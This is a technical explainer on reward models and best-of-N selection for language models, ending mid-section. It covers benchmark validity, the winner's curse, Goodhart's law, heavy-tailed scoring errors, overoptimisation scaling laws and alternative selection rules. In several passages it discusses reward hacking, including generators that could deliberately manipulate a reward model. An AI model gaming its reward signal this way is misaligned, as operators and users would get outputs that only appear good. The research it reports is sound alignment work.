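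The advantage of step scoring in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over to other subjects. *ContextPRM (2025)* attributes this difficulty to domain-specific training signals. It instead trains a step scorer to judge whether each step follows coherently from its context, and reports consistent gains outside mathematics.

Writing out a judgment does not guarantee more accurate scores. The top model on RewardBench 2 was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that outputs only a number. It averaged 84.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, averaged 79.5%. Gemini led in mathematics, with 89.8% to Skywork's 77.6%, which fits the idea that written reasoning helps most when there is something to work out. These judges date from the first half of 2025, and today's language models are much stronger, so the overall order may well have changed.

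### What the benchmarks measure

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts in six categories: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and ties. In most categories, the reward model scores four answers and passes if the single correct one comes first, so guessing gives 25%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs of answers. Some of that drop comes from the larger number of answers. A model that scores the correct answer above a wrong one 90% of the time would score it above three wrong ones only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

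The ties category is unusual because it tests the gaps between scores as well as their order. For a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow", every correct answer should outscore every wrong one. The gap between correct and wrong answers should also be larger than the spread among the correct ones, so that the reward model doesn't score "red" much higher than "green".

Malik and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts best-of-N results. They used 113 reward models to pick from 16 answers per prompt, all from one generator, on seven tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other skills. Average benchmark scores and average best-of-16 results had a correlation of 0.87. An earlier benchmark, *RM-Bench (2024)*, had found a similar relationship on one programming test and one mathematics test. This is good evidence that the benchmark can separate weak reward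 models from strong ones, but it doesn't establish that a high-scoring model is safe to use with a thousand candidates, because the experiment tested only 16 per prompt.

The benchmark predicted training results less well. When Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models for reinforcement learning, all the decent ones gave similar results. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model family than the generator or had been trained on a different mix of prompts. A developer who trains with the top-ranked reward model could therefore get worse results than with a lower-ranked one built from the same base model as the generator.

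The benchmark *RMGAP (2026)* evaluates how well 24 model configurations handle diverse preferences. It checks whether each one picks the best of four answers and whether its ranking stays the same when the prompt is reworded. A reward model can put the right answer first and still reorder the others when the wording changes, which suggests that it reacts to phrasing.

Benchmarks seem to predict best-of-N performance less well when the task is to match personal taste. *Personalized RewardBench (2026)* found a rank correlation of 0.26 (1 would be perfect agreement) between reward models' ranking on its benchmark and their ranking in best-of-N. For two older personalised benchmarks, the correlation was 0.09. These values come from only six reward models, so the differences between them could easily be chance. Still, they suggest that the 0.87 for RewardBench 2 is specific to its tasks, most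 of which have answers that a program can check.

### Average accuracy and the top few scores

Suppose a reward model ranks a generator's outputs perfectly, except that the highest 1% of scores all go to bad answers. Only pairs that include one of those answers can be ranked wrongly, and they make up about 2% of random pairs, so the model's accuracy is at least 98%. That would look excellent on a benchmark. But best-of-N would return one of the bad answers 4% of the time with 4 candidates, 47% with 64, and 92% with 256.

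Pairwise accuracy measures how well the reward model orders responses across the whole ranking, but best-of-N uses only the top of that ranking, and a smaller fraction of it as the number of candidates grows. A test with four candidates therefore tells us little about how accurate the model is within that fraction.

High-ranking reward models show signs of this problem. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) had six top-ranked models from RewardBench 2 score 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so a wrong answer could still get the highest score in a large pool. In some settings, best-of-N accuracy fell as the number of candidates grew, even though the pool became more likely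 to contain a correct answer.

It is less clear how common such failures are. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. The highest-scoring eighth of answers was worse than the average answer in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing short programs. Selecting answers by InternLM2-7B's scores was 17 percentage points less accurate there than picking at random, and selecting by the scores of the much larger Nemotron-340B was nearly 8 points less accurate.

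Ordinary rank accuracy was also a good warning sign. Gui and colleagues tried to predict where limiting the number of candidates would improve results on fresh data. Their measure of the top scores identified those cases with an AUC of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and rank accuracy achieved 0.97. With only nine such cases among 130 tests, that difference is too small to be meaningful. In theory, a reward model can rank very well overall and still fail among its top scores, but in these tests the models that failed at the top were mostly bad at ranking in general.

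That result is less reassuring than it seems. The rank accuracy was measured on the same task and the same generator's answers, with the correct ones known, whereas a leaderboard average covers many tasks and other generators. Also, a pool of 32 candidates contains an answer from the top 0.1% of scores only about 3% of the time, while a system that draws a thousand candidates would pick most of its winners from that top 0.1%.

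## Why the highest-scoring candidate is overrated

A reward model whose scores are right on average can still overrate nearly every candidate it ranks first. A candidate usually comes first in a large pool partly because it is good and partly because the model happened to score it too highly. The more candidates there are, the more the model is likely to have overrated the top one.

### Purely random errors

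Suppose a candidate's score $S$ is its true reward $R$ plus an error $\varepsilon$:

$$S = R + \varepsilon$$

Let $R$ and the error $\varepsilon$ be independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, so scores are correct on average across all candidates. This reward model would rank 75% of random pairs of candidates correctly.

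The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, or 1.414. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.508, so the winner's expected score is 2.508 × 1.414 = 3.55. Each score is the sum of $R$ and $\varepsilon$, which have the same distribution, so each accounts for half of any given score on average. The winner's expected true reward is therefore 1.77, and the other 1.77 is error.

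| Candidates (N) | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true reward | True reward with an error-free score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

With 100 candidates, the reward model overrates the winner about 99% of the time. Drawing more candidates still improves the winner, although random errors reduce the benefit of selection. Between 100 and 10,000 candidates, the error in the winning score grows from 1.77 to 2.72, and the winner's true reward grows by the same amount.

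If the errors are larger or smaller than this, the split changes. Gao and colleagues prove that for normally distributed true reward and errors,

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid S=s] = \mathbb{E}[R] + \big(s-\mathbb{E}[R]-\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

If the scoring errors have three times the variance of the true reward, only a quarter of the highest-scoring candidate's lead over the average candidate is real.

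Decision theorists call this overstatement the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same result for systems that repeatedly propose changes and keep the one that measures best. The paper notes that the result matches the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of a selected trait passes to the next generation. It also shows that a cutoff can cause overrating even with only one candidate. Suppose a change does harm of size $e$, measurement noise has a standard deviation of $e$, and the system accepts the change only if it seems to help. When the system accepts such a change, the measurement overstates its effect by about $1.53e$ on average. Similarly, a bank that sends only replies scoring above 0.65 will tend to send overrated ones, even if the generator drafts a single reply per customer.

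Anyone who knows the size of the errors can correct the forecast. In the example, halving the winning score gives an unbiased estimate of its true reward, but halving every score leaves the same candidate in first place. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one candidate scores 3 with an error variance of 3, and another scores 2 with an error variance of 1. With true reward distributed as before, their expected true rewards are 0.75 and 1, so the lower-scoring candidate is the better choice. A reward model that outputs only a single number for each candidate doesn't provide the error variances needed for this correction.

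### Two kinds of Goodhart's law

Overrating the winner is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, describes four mechanisms behind the law, following a 2018 classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. Two of them matter most for best-of-N.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest applicants will probably play less well than their height suggests, but still better than applicants picked at random. The normal example above works the same way.

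Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases so unusual that the correlation between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. A person almost nine feet tall probably has a growth disorder that makes running difficult, so at that height, being taller predicts being worse at basketball. *Embedded Agency* notes that this failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system is scaled up.

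The other two mechanisms are causal and adversarial. In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal share a cause, so raising one doesn't raise the other. For example, long answers may be better on average because they tend to be informative, but padding an answer doesn't add information. In adversarial Goodhart, the generator manipulates the score.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Regressional Goodhart can also eliminate the benefit of selection if large errors are common enough. Whether it does depends on the upper tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger.

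An error distribution has a heavy upper tail if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(\varepsilon > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t>0$$

The normal distribution has a light tail. A standard normal error exceeds 3 about once in 740 draws and exceeds 6 about once in a billion. With a power-law tail such as $P(\varepsilon > x) = x^{-3}$, doubling the threshold makes the event only eight times rarer, however high the threshold is.

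To see how the tail affects selection, suppose candidates are either good, with a true reward of 1, or bad, with a true reward of 0. A candidate scores $s$ if it is good and its error is $s-1$, or if it is bad and its error is $s$. The probability density of the first error divided by that of the second measures how strong the evidence is that a candidate scoring $s$ is good. The table gives this ratio for a standard normal error, a Laplace error of scale 1 (whose tail is exactly exponential), and the power law.

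| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 245 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 20 | about 300 million | 2.7 | 1.2 |

With normally distributed scoring errors, a higher score is always stronger evidence that a candidate is good, because a bad candidate would need a much rarer error to reach the same score. With Laplace errors, the evidence stops getting stronger beyond a certain score. With power-law errors, it shrinks toward zero at high scores, because an error of 20 is only slightly less likely than an error of 19.

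The winning score rises with N, so the same pattern applies to best-of-N. If one candidate in ten is good and the scoring errors are normally distributed, the winner of a huge pool is almost certainly good. With Laplace errors, the winner's chance of being good never exceeds 23%. With power-law errors, that chance rises at first but eventually returns to 10%, the same as picking at random. Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases where the true reward has a maximum and the errors are independent of it.

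The decline can appear only at large N. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N with heavy-tailed Student-t errors, whose tails get heavier as the distribution's parameter decreases. With parameters from 2.5 to 6, true reward rose and then fell within 512 candidates, however closely the scores correlated with true reward. With a parameter of 30, it was still rising at 512, although the theorem implies that it must eventually fall. A curve that rises up to the largest N tested therefore doesn't show whether true reward would keep rising in larger pools.

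Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a similar result for true rewards with no maximum. They studied how the average true reward of outputs scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of true reward and heavy-tailed, and the tail of true reward is sufficiently lighter, that average falls back to the generator's average without selection. If the tail of the error is light enough, the average grows without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the severity of the problem depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

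### What the theorem says about training and selection

Kwa and colleagues mainly studied reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty, and their central theorem shows that this penalty can fail completely. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL budget above zero, some generator reaches the target within the budget. When the heavy tail comes from errors and true reward is light-tailed, such a generator can have no higher true reward than the original, a failure they call catastrophic Goodhart.

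A numerical example shows why the penalty fails. Suppose scores average zero and the chance of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. The original generator then scores above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. If training raises that rate to once in a thousand, the average score rises by more than 1 point. The KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats, compared with 0.19 nats for best-of-2, because 99.9% of outputs are unaffected. With a higher threshold, the same gain requires even less KL divergence.

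Best-of-N can't make rare outputs common as easily, because it multiplies the probability of any output by at most N. Making an output a million times more common would take at least a million candidates. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses this limit to bound the proxy reward that best-of-N can reach at a given N. The bound covers some heavy-tailed distributions, though not power laws, and grows only as a power of $\log N$. The paper concludes that best-of-N avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart in these cases. But with independent heavy-tailed errors, the winner's true reward can still fall back to the average as N grows, even when its proxy reward stays within the bound.

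### The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested

The theorem would be alarming if real reward models had heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a small one based on Pythia 1.4B. They couldn't observe the errors directly, so they examined the models' scores.

Starling's scores on 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail. An automated search also looked for token sequences with very high scores. The highest-scoring sequence it found was so improbable that using it for 1% of outputs would take more than 13 nats of KL divergence, and this would raise the average score by less than 0.03.

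This is decent evidence that the two models' scores weren't heavy-tailed over the range tested. But 16,000 samples are too few to learn much about events rarer than one in 16,000, and the search covered only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. Light-tailed scores are also only evidence, not proof, that the errors are light-tailed. Both models are small and several years old, and Kwa and colleagues expect that heavy tails could appear in future reward models.

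Even a light-tailed distribution of scores doesn't show whether the high-scoring candidates are good. One of the reward models that Gui and colleagues tested on short programs was Starling-7B, probably the same model. Choosing from 32 programs by its scores was 16.5 percentage points less accurate than picking at random. They also tried to predict where limiting N would help, using only the spread of the top scores, and did no better than guessing.

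So there must be another way for selection to fail. In their theorems about light-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues assume that the errors are independent of true reward, but they acknowledge that this seems to be false in practice.

### Errors that depend on quality

The pattern that Yano and colleagues found in real reward models, with lower but more variable scores for wrong answers, is one such dependence. They analyse it with normal distributions. Let correct answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of $n$ draws is roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean. The best wrong answer therefore catches up with the best correct one at about

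$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

With $\mu_c = 1$, $\mu_w = 0$ and $\sigma_c = 1$, the table gives the result for three hypothetical reward models that differ only in how much their scores for wrong answers vary.

| Standard deviation for wrong answers | Correct answer outscores a wrong one | Crossover $n^\star$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 74% | about 270,000 |
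| 1.3 | 73% | about 260 |
| 1.5 | 71% | about 7 |

The formula is rough, and a more exact calculation puts these crossovers four to eight times higher, but the pattern is the same. Three reward models that look almost identical on a test of pairwise accuracy can differ by a factor of tens of thousands in the number of candidates they can handle. Yano and colleagues show that pairwise accuracy does determine the effect of adding a second candidate, which helps whenever correct answers outscore wrong ones more than half the time. In large pools, the variances determine the outcome, and the extra candidates then do harm.

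Picking the highest-scoring candidate can even be worse than picking one at random. Gui and colleagues prove that if scoring errors are normally distributed but their variance depends on true reward, then as the pool grows, the winner's true reward converges to the level where scores are noisiest. If poor candidates have the noisiest scores, a large enough pool will produce a poor winner. In one of their simulations, best-of-N performance fell as N increased, even though the reward model had a rank accuracy of 83%.

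Extremal Goodhart can happen without randomness. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model predicts the outcome of a treatment whose strength ranges from 0 to 1. The data contain no noise, and the model's average error can be made very small. But the model is badly wrong about the strongest treatment, which is the one it recommends. It predicts a gain from that treatment when the real benefit is zero.

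Answer length could cause the same failure in a language model. Gao and colleagues explain that if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Selection would then favour answers longer than any in the training data, even when the extra length no longer improves them. The researchers saw optimised generators write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

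### The 2022 experiment on overoptimisation

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the decline. Human labels for so many outputs would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. For each of 100,000 pairs of outputs, the gold model marked the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back 10,000 of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then used best-of-N to select outputs by proxy score, and scored the selected outputs with the gold model.

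As N grew, the average gold score of the selected outputs rose, reached a peak and fell, while their proxy score kept rising. A simple law fitted the gold scores well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the generator's average, and the KL divergence comes from the usual best-of-N formula, $\log N - (N-1)/N$. Gao and colleagues chose this law after seeing results up to $N = 1{,}000$, but before running the experiment up to $N = 60{,}000$. The law predicted the new results well, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

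The law's slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gain peaks at $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, or 4 nats of KL divergence. For large N the KL divergence is about $\log N - 1$, so $\log N$ is about 5 and N is about 148.

| Candidates (N) | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
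| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, ten candidates provide 83% of the greatest possible gain, and increasing the number from 148 to 1,000 loses only 5% of that gain. The exact position of the peak therefore matters less than it might seem. That position is very sensitive to $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from about 148 candidates to about 1,400.

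Purely random errors wouldn't produce this curve. In the normal example, the winner's true reward grows almost linearly with $d$, from 0.93 times $d$ at 100 candidates to 0.95 times $d$ at 10,000. Such errors reduce $\alpha$ but leave $\beta$ close to zero. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which the reward model scores outputs unlike those it was trained on. That explanation is plausible, but the curve alone doesn't establish it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely cause is a dependence between errors and true reward, though they don't rule out heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models.

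Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so selection could go further before the gold score began to fall. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger generator started with a higher gold score and gained less from selection, but its score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. That comparison involved only two generators, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

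Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different law, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later found the same shape in methods that train a generator directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the generator's summaries, so the rise and fall doesn't depend on using a gold reward model. A law quadratic in $d$, like the one for best-of-N, fitted their results about as well as the reinforcement learning law.

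These are old experiments on weak models. Gao and colleagues didn't think their generators could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they warned that the laws might not hold for generators that can.

### How many candidates the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. Let $M$ again be the number of training comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that selection may use. Their theory says that the greatest attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

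$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

For best-of-$N$, $K$ is close to $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of candidates. The best of $N$ normal draws is about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations above the mean.

The $\log M$ term comes from a counting argument. Aouad and colleagues imagine a large universe of responses with independent, normally distributed true rewards, of which a fraction $p$ is relevant to any given prompt. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different responses, so it contains information about at most $2pM$ relevant ones on average. It says nothing about the rest, whose expected true reward is just the average. Even a perfect use of the data therefore can't do better than finding the best of about $2pM$ responses. This limits the gain to

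$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward.

Once $K$ exceeds this logarithm, the data limit the gain and more candidates can't increase it. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing $K$ in proportion to $\log(pM)$. For best-of-N, the number of candidates should then grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, so ten times the data would support ten times as many candidates.

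That rule is optimistic. The method used to prove that the gain is achievable compares every pair within a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, so it can find only the best relevant response in that set. On that basis, ten times the data would support only about three times as many candidates. The two rules differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt 2$ in attainable gain, but by much more in N. For $M = 300{,}000$, the relevant responses come from a set of 600,000 under the first rule and 775 under the second. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset either, so an operator can't use the theory to choose N.

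If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling what 600 comparisons can achieve would take $600^4$ comparisons, or about 130 billion.

The theory predicts a plateau, but Gao and colleagues observed a decline. The difference comes from how the reward model scores unfamiliar responses. The ideal scorer in the proof gives every response its expected true reward given the data, so a response the data don't cover gets an average score and can't beat one known to be good. A neural network instead extrapolates, and gives some unfamiliar responses very high scores. As the number of candidates grows too large for the amount of data, the winner is increasingly likely to be one of these unfamiliar responses.

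Aouad and colleagues tested the law in their experiment with the 70-billion-parameter gold model, using proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached at any N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. A law proportional to $\sqrt M$ explained 80.3%, and one proportional to $M$ explained 57.1%.

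The results clearly rule out fast growth, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. For the same proxy, $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation, and with noisy labels it fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was statistically significant only for the two larger proxies when trained without noise. Each fit used only ten trained reward models.

The larger datasets in the experiment also covered more prompts, because each prompt contributed 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so some of the improvement attributed to more comparisons may have come from a wider range of prompts. A bank with 300,000 comparisons about failed transfers shouldn't expect its reward model to support as many candidates on questions about mortgages.

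Aouad and colleagues also used the gold scores to choose the best N, which an operator without access to the true reward can't do. Their results measure the gain at the ideal N, so a system that draws too many candidates would gain less.

### A gold reward model is not human judgment

Both experiments measure how far the proxy departs from another reward model, the gold model. This made the experiments affordable and repeatable, but they don't measure the gold model's own errors.

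In an example from Gao and colleagues' appendix, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the proxy was one of the smaller ones, with 12 million parameters. With 10 candidates, best-of-N chose "A sponge", the right answer. With 100, it chose a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a negative gold score, as the theory of overoptimisation predicts. With 30,000, it chose a pothole. The gold score was 0.48 for the sponge and 0.55 for the pothole, so by the experiment's measure, the pothole was the best of the three answers.

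Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup misses the gap between the labels and what people actually want, such as when labellers choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked. They also warn that reward models tend to make correlated errors. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate confident nonsense, selecting it counts as an improvement, so real quality could start to decline at a smaller N than the gold scores indicate. Aouad and colleagues used a newer and much larger gold model, which probably makes fewer such mistakes, but they too leave a test with human preferences to future work.

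## Selection rules that rely less on the highest score

The top-scoring candidate is probably overrated, and an operator can address this in the selection step without changing the generator or the reward model. The simplest change is to draw fewer candidates. Other rules choose partly at random among high-scoring candidates, or penalize candidates whose scores look unreliable.

### Stopping at a smaller N

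To tune N, the operator needs a set of test prompts and some way of grading answers by true reward. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each test prompt, draw a large batch of outputs and record the proxy reward and true reward of each.
2. For each N, work out the average true reward of the output that best-of-N would return.
3. Use the N with the highest average on future prompts.

The second step needs no new samples. If a batch of $m$ outputs is ranked from lowest score to highest, the probability that the output at rank $i$ is the highest-scoring member of a random pool of $N$ outputs from the batch is $\binom{i-1}{N-1}/\binom{m}{N}$, because the other $N - 1$ candidates must all rank below it.

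In a hypothetical example, let $u$ be an output's score percentile, from 0 to 1, and let its true reward be $u - 0.5u^{99}$. For most outputs, true reward is then almost equal to the percentile. It peaks near the 96th percentile and falls to 0.5 for the very highest scores, which makes those outputs no better than a median one. This reward model would order about 99% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-N selects percentile $u$ with density $Nu^{N-1}$, so the average true reward is

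$$\frac{N}{N+1}-\frac{N}{2(N+99)}$$

This average peaks at 0.87 with 15 candidates, then falls to 0.74 with 100 and 0.54 with 1,000.

Tuning N assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts and that one N suits them all. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know at which N the decline begins, especially for an individual prompt.

### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced, draws N candidates and scores them as usual. It then picks one at random, giving candidate $i$ the probability

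$$P(i)=\frac{\exp(\hat r(x,y_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\hat r(x,y_j)/\tau)}$$

This formula is called a softmax. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores, and is separate from the generator's sampling temperature. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-N. As $\tau$ grows, the rule approaches choosing a candidate uniformly at random, which is equivalent to releasing a single random output from the generator. Some papers use $1/\tau$ as the setting, so a larger value there favours high scores more strongly.

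The table applies both kinds of selection to the bank's four replies.

| Candidate | Score | Best-of-N | Soft, $\tau=0.1$ | Soft, $\tau=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lists common reasons | 0.62 | 0% | 5.0% | 21.8% |
| B: explains this failure | 0.71 | 0% | 12.3% | 26.1% |
| C: quotes the account number | 0.90 | 100% | 82.2% | 38.1% |
| D: refuses to discuss it | 0.40 | 0% | 0.6% | 14.0% |

At the higher temperature, the bank still sends the forbidden reply (C) 38% of the time and now sends the useless refusal 14% of the time. No temperature can bring C below 25%, because a softmax never gives the top-scoring candidate less than an equal share. Soft selection reduces the harm from an overrated candidate but can't enforce a hard safety constraint.

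Unlike best-of-N, the rule depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the temperature $\tau$, so an operator who changes the reward model has to set $\tau$ again. Converting scores to percentiles first avoids some of this problem.

With a fixed temperature, adding candidates doesn't keep increasing the pressure on the reward model. As N grows, the distribution of selected outputs approaches

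$$\pi_\tau(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(\hat r(x,y)/\tau)$$

This distribution is the exact solution to the usual RLHF objective with the same $\tau$. Soft best-of-N therefore uses sampling to approximate the generator that ideal training on the same reward model would produce. Any errors in that reward model that the KL penalty doesn't suppress would also affect its outputs.

### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

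Soft best-of-N has two settings, N and the temperature. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, which has only one, the mean $\mu$ of a Poisson distribution. It draws a random whole number from that distribution, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-N with that many candidates.

Averaging the best-of-N density over the random pool size gives the density of the selected percentile:

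$$q_\mu(u)=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}(k+1)u^k=(\mu u+1)e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

Best-of-Poisson is very close to the ideal distribution above. If scores are percentiles, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the ideal distribution with the same average proxy reward. An operator can therefore imitate RLHF training at many different strengths by changing $\mu$, without training a generator for each one.

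The rule doesn't prevent reward hacking. In the experiments, true reward rose and then fell as $\mu$ increased, as it did for best-of-N. Another drawback is that the pool size is random. With $\mu=3$, the system draws four candidates on average, but for about one prompt in twenty it draws only one and sends it to the user regardless of its score.

Khalaf and colleagues also provide an algorithm, HedgeTune, for choosing the setting of any of these rules. It takes a sample of outputs with both proxy and true rewards, converts the proxy rewards to percentiles, and looks for the setting at which a small increase no longer changes average true reward. For best-of-N, with $r(u)$ as the average true reward at percentile $u$, that condition is

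$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0$$

For soft best-of-N, the condition is that true reward and score percentile have zero covariance among the outputs the rule selects. The operator should lower the temperature until the higher-scoring outputs in that group no longer tend to be better.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that average true reward has at most one peak or trough as the setting changes. The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose outputs are good (true reward 1) between the 50th and 99th percentiles of score and above the 99.999th, and bad (true reward 0) otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good output 49% of the time with one candidate, 93% with six, 1% with a thousand, and almost always with a million. For best-of-N, the claim holds if true reward rises to a single peak and then falls as the score percentile increases.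 That is probably common, but an operator should plot the whole curve of average true reward before trusting the setting that HedgeTune finds.

In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to one prompt and made true reward fall as proxy reward rose among the highest-scoring responses. When only the top 5% were affected, soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 candidates upward. HedgeTune also found the settings that maximized true reward for best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson.

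Khalaf and colleagues then trained small proxy reward models (44 million parameters) on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger gold reward model. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. When true reward rose and then fell, best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson each had a setting that maximised it, and soft best-of-N with a well-chosen temperature reached the peak without the later decline. They note that an ordinary search over settings can find a good one in such cases. When a proxy was wrong throughout, the best setting was no selection.

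Soft selection's gains are mostly over best-of-N with too many candidates. A well-chosen smaller N also removes the decline, so these results are stronger evidence for tuning N than for soft selection.

### When smoothing helps

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, compare upper bounds on how much true reward the hard and soft rules can lose relative to the best possible output. Both rewards are percentiles. Let $p^*$ be the generator's probability of producing an output with the highest true reward, and $\hat p$ its probability of producing one with the highest proxy reward. With unlimited candidates, the bounds are

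$$\text{best-of-N:}\quad e_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat p}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p^*}}\right)$$

$$\text{soft best-of-N:}\quad e_\tau\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat p}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p^*}}\right)+\tau\log\frac{1}{p^*}$$

Here $e_{\max}$ is the largest error in any score, and $e_\tau$ is an average error that gives extra weight to large ones. Raising the temperature reduces the effect of the worst errors, but it also makes the rule pass over the best candidate more often, which increases the last term. Soft selection has the better bound when the reduction is larger than the increase. If the reward model makes no errors, best-of-N has the better bound.

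That logic is sensible, but the bounds are too loose to guide an operator. If both probabilities are 1%, the best-of-N bound is 20 times the largest error. The loss can't exceed 1 on this scale, so the bound is uninformative once any score is off by more than 0.05. A rule with a smaller bound also doesn't necessarily have a smaller actual loss.

Aminian and colleagues tested soft selection on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They drew up to 256 candidates from a generator with 1 billion parameters and had a language model judge how harmless the selected answers were. With a weak reward model, best-of-N got worse in large pools, and soft selection reduced the decline. The effect was small, since average harmlessness scores stayed roughly between 0.48 and 0.52. With a strong reward model, the scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85. Replacing a weak reward model may therefore help much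 more than using soft selection with it.

### Pessimism by rejection sampling

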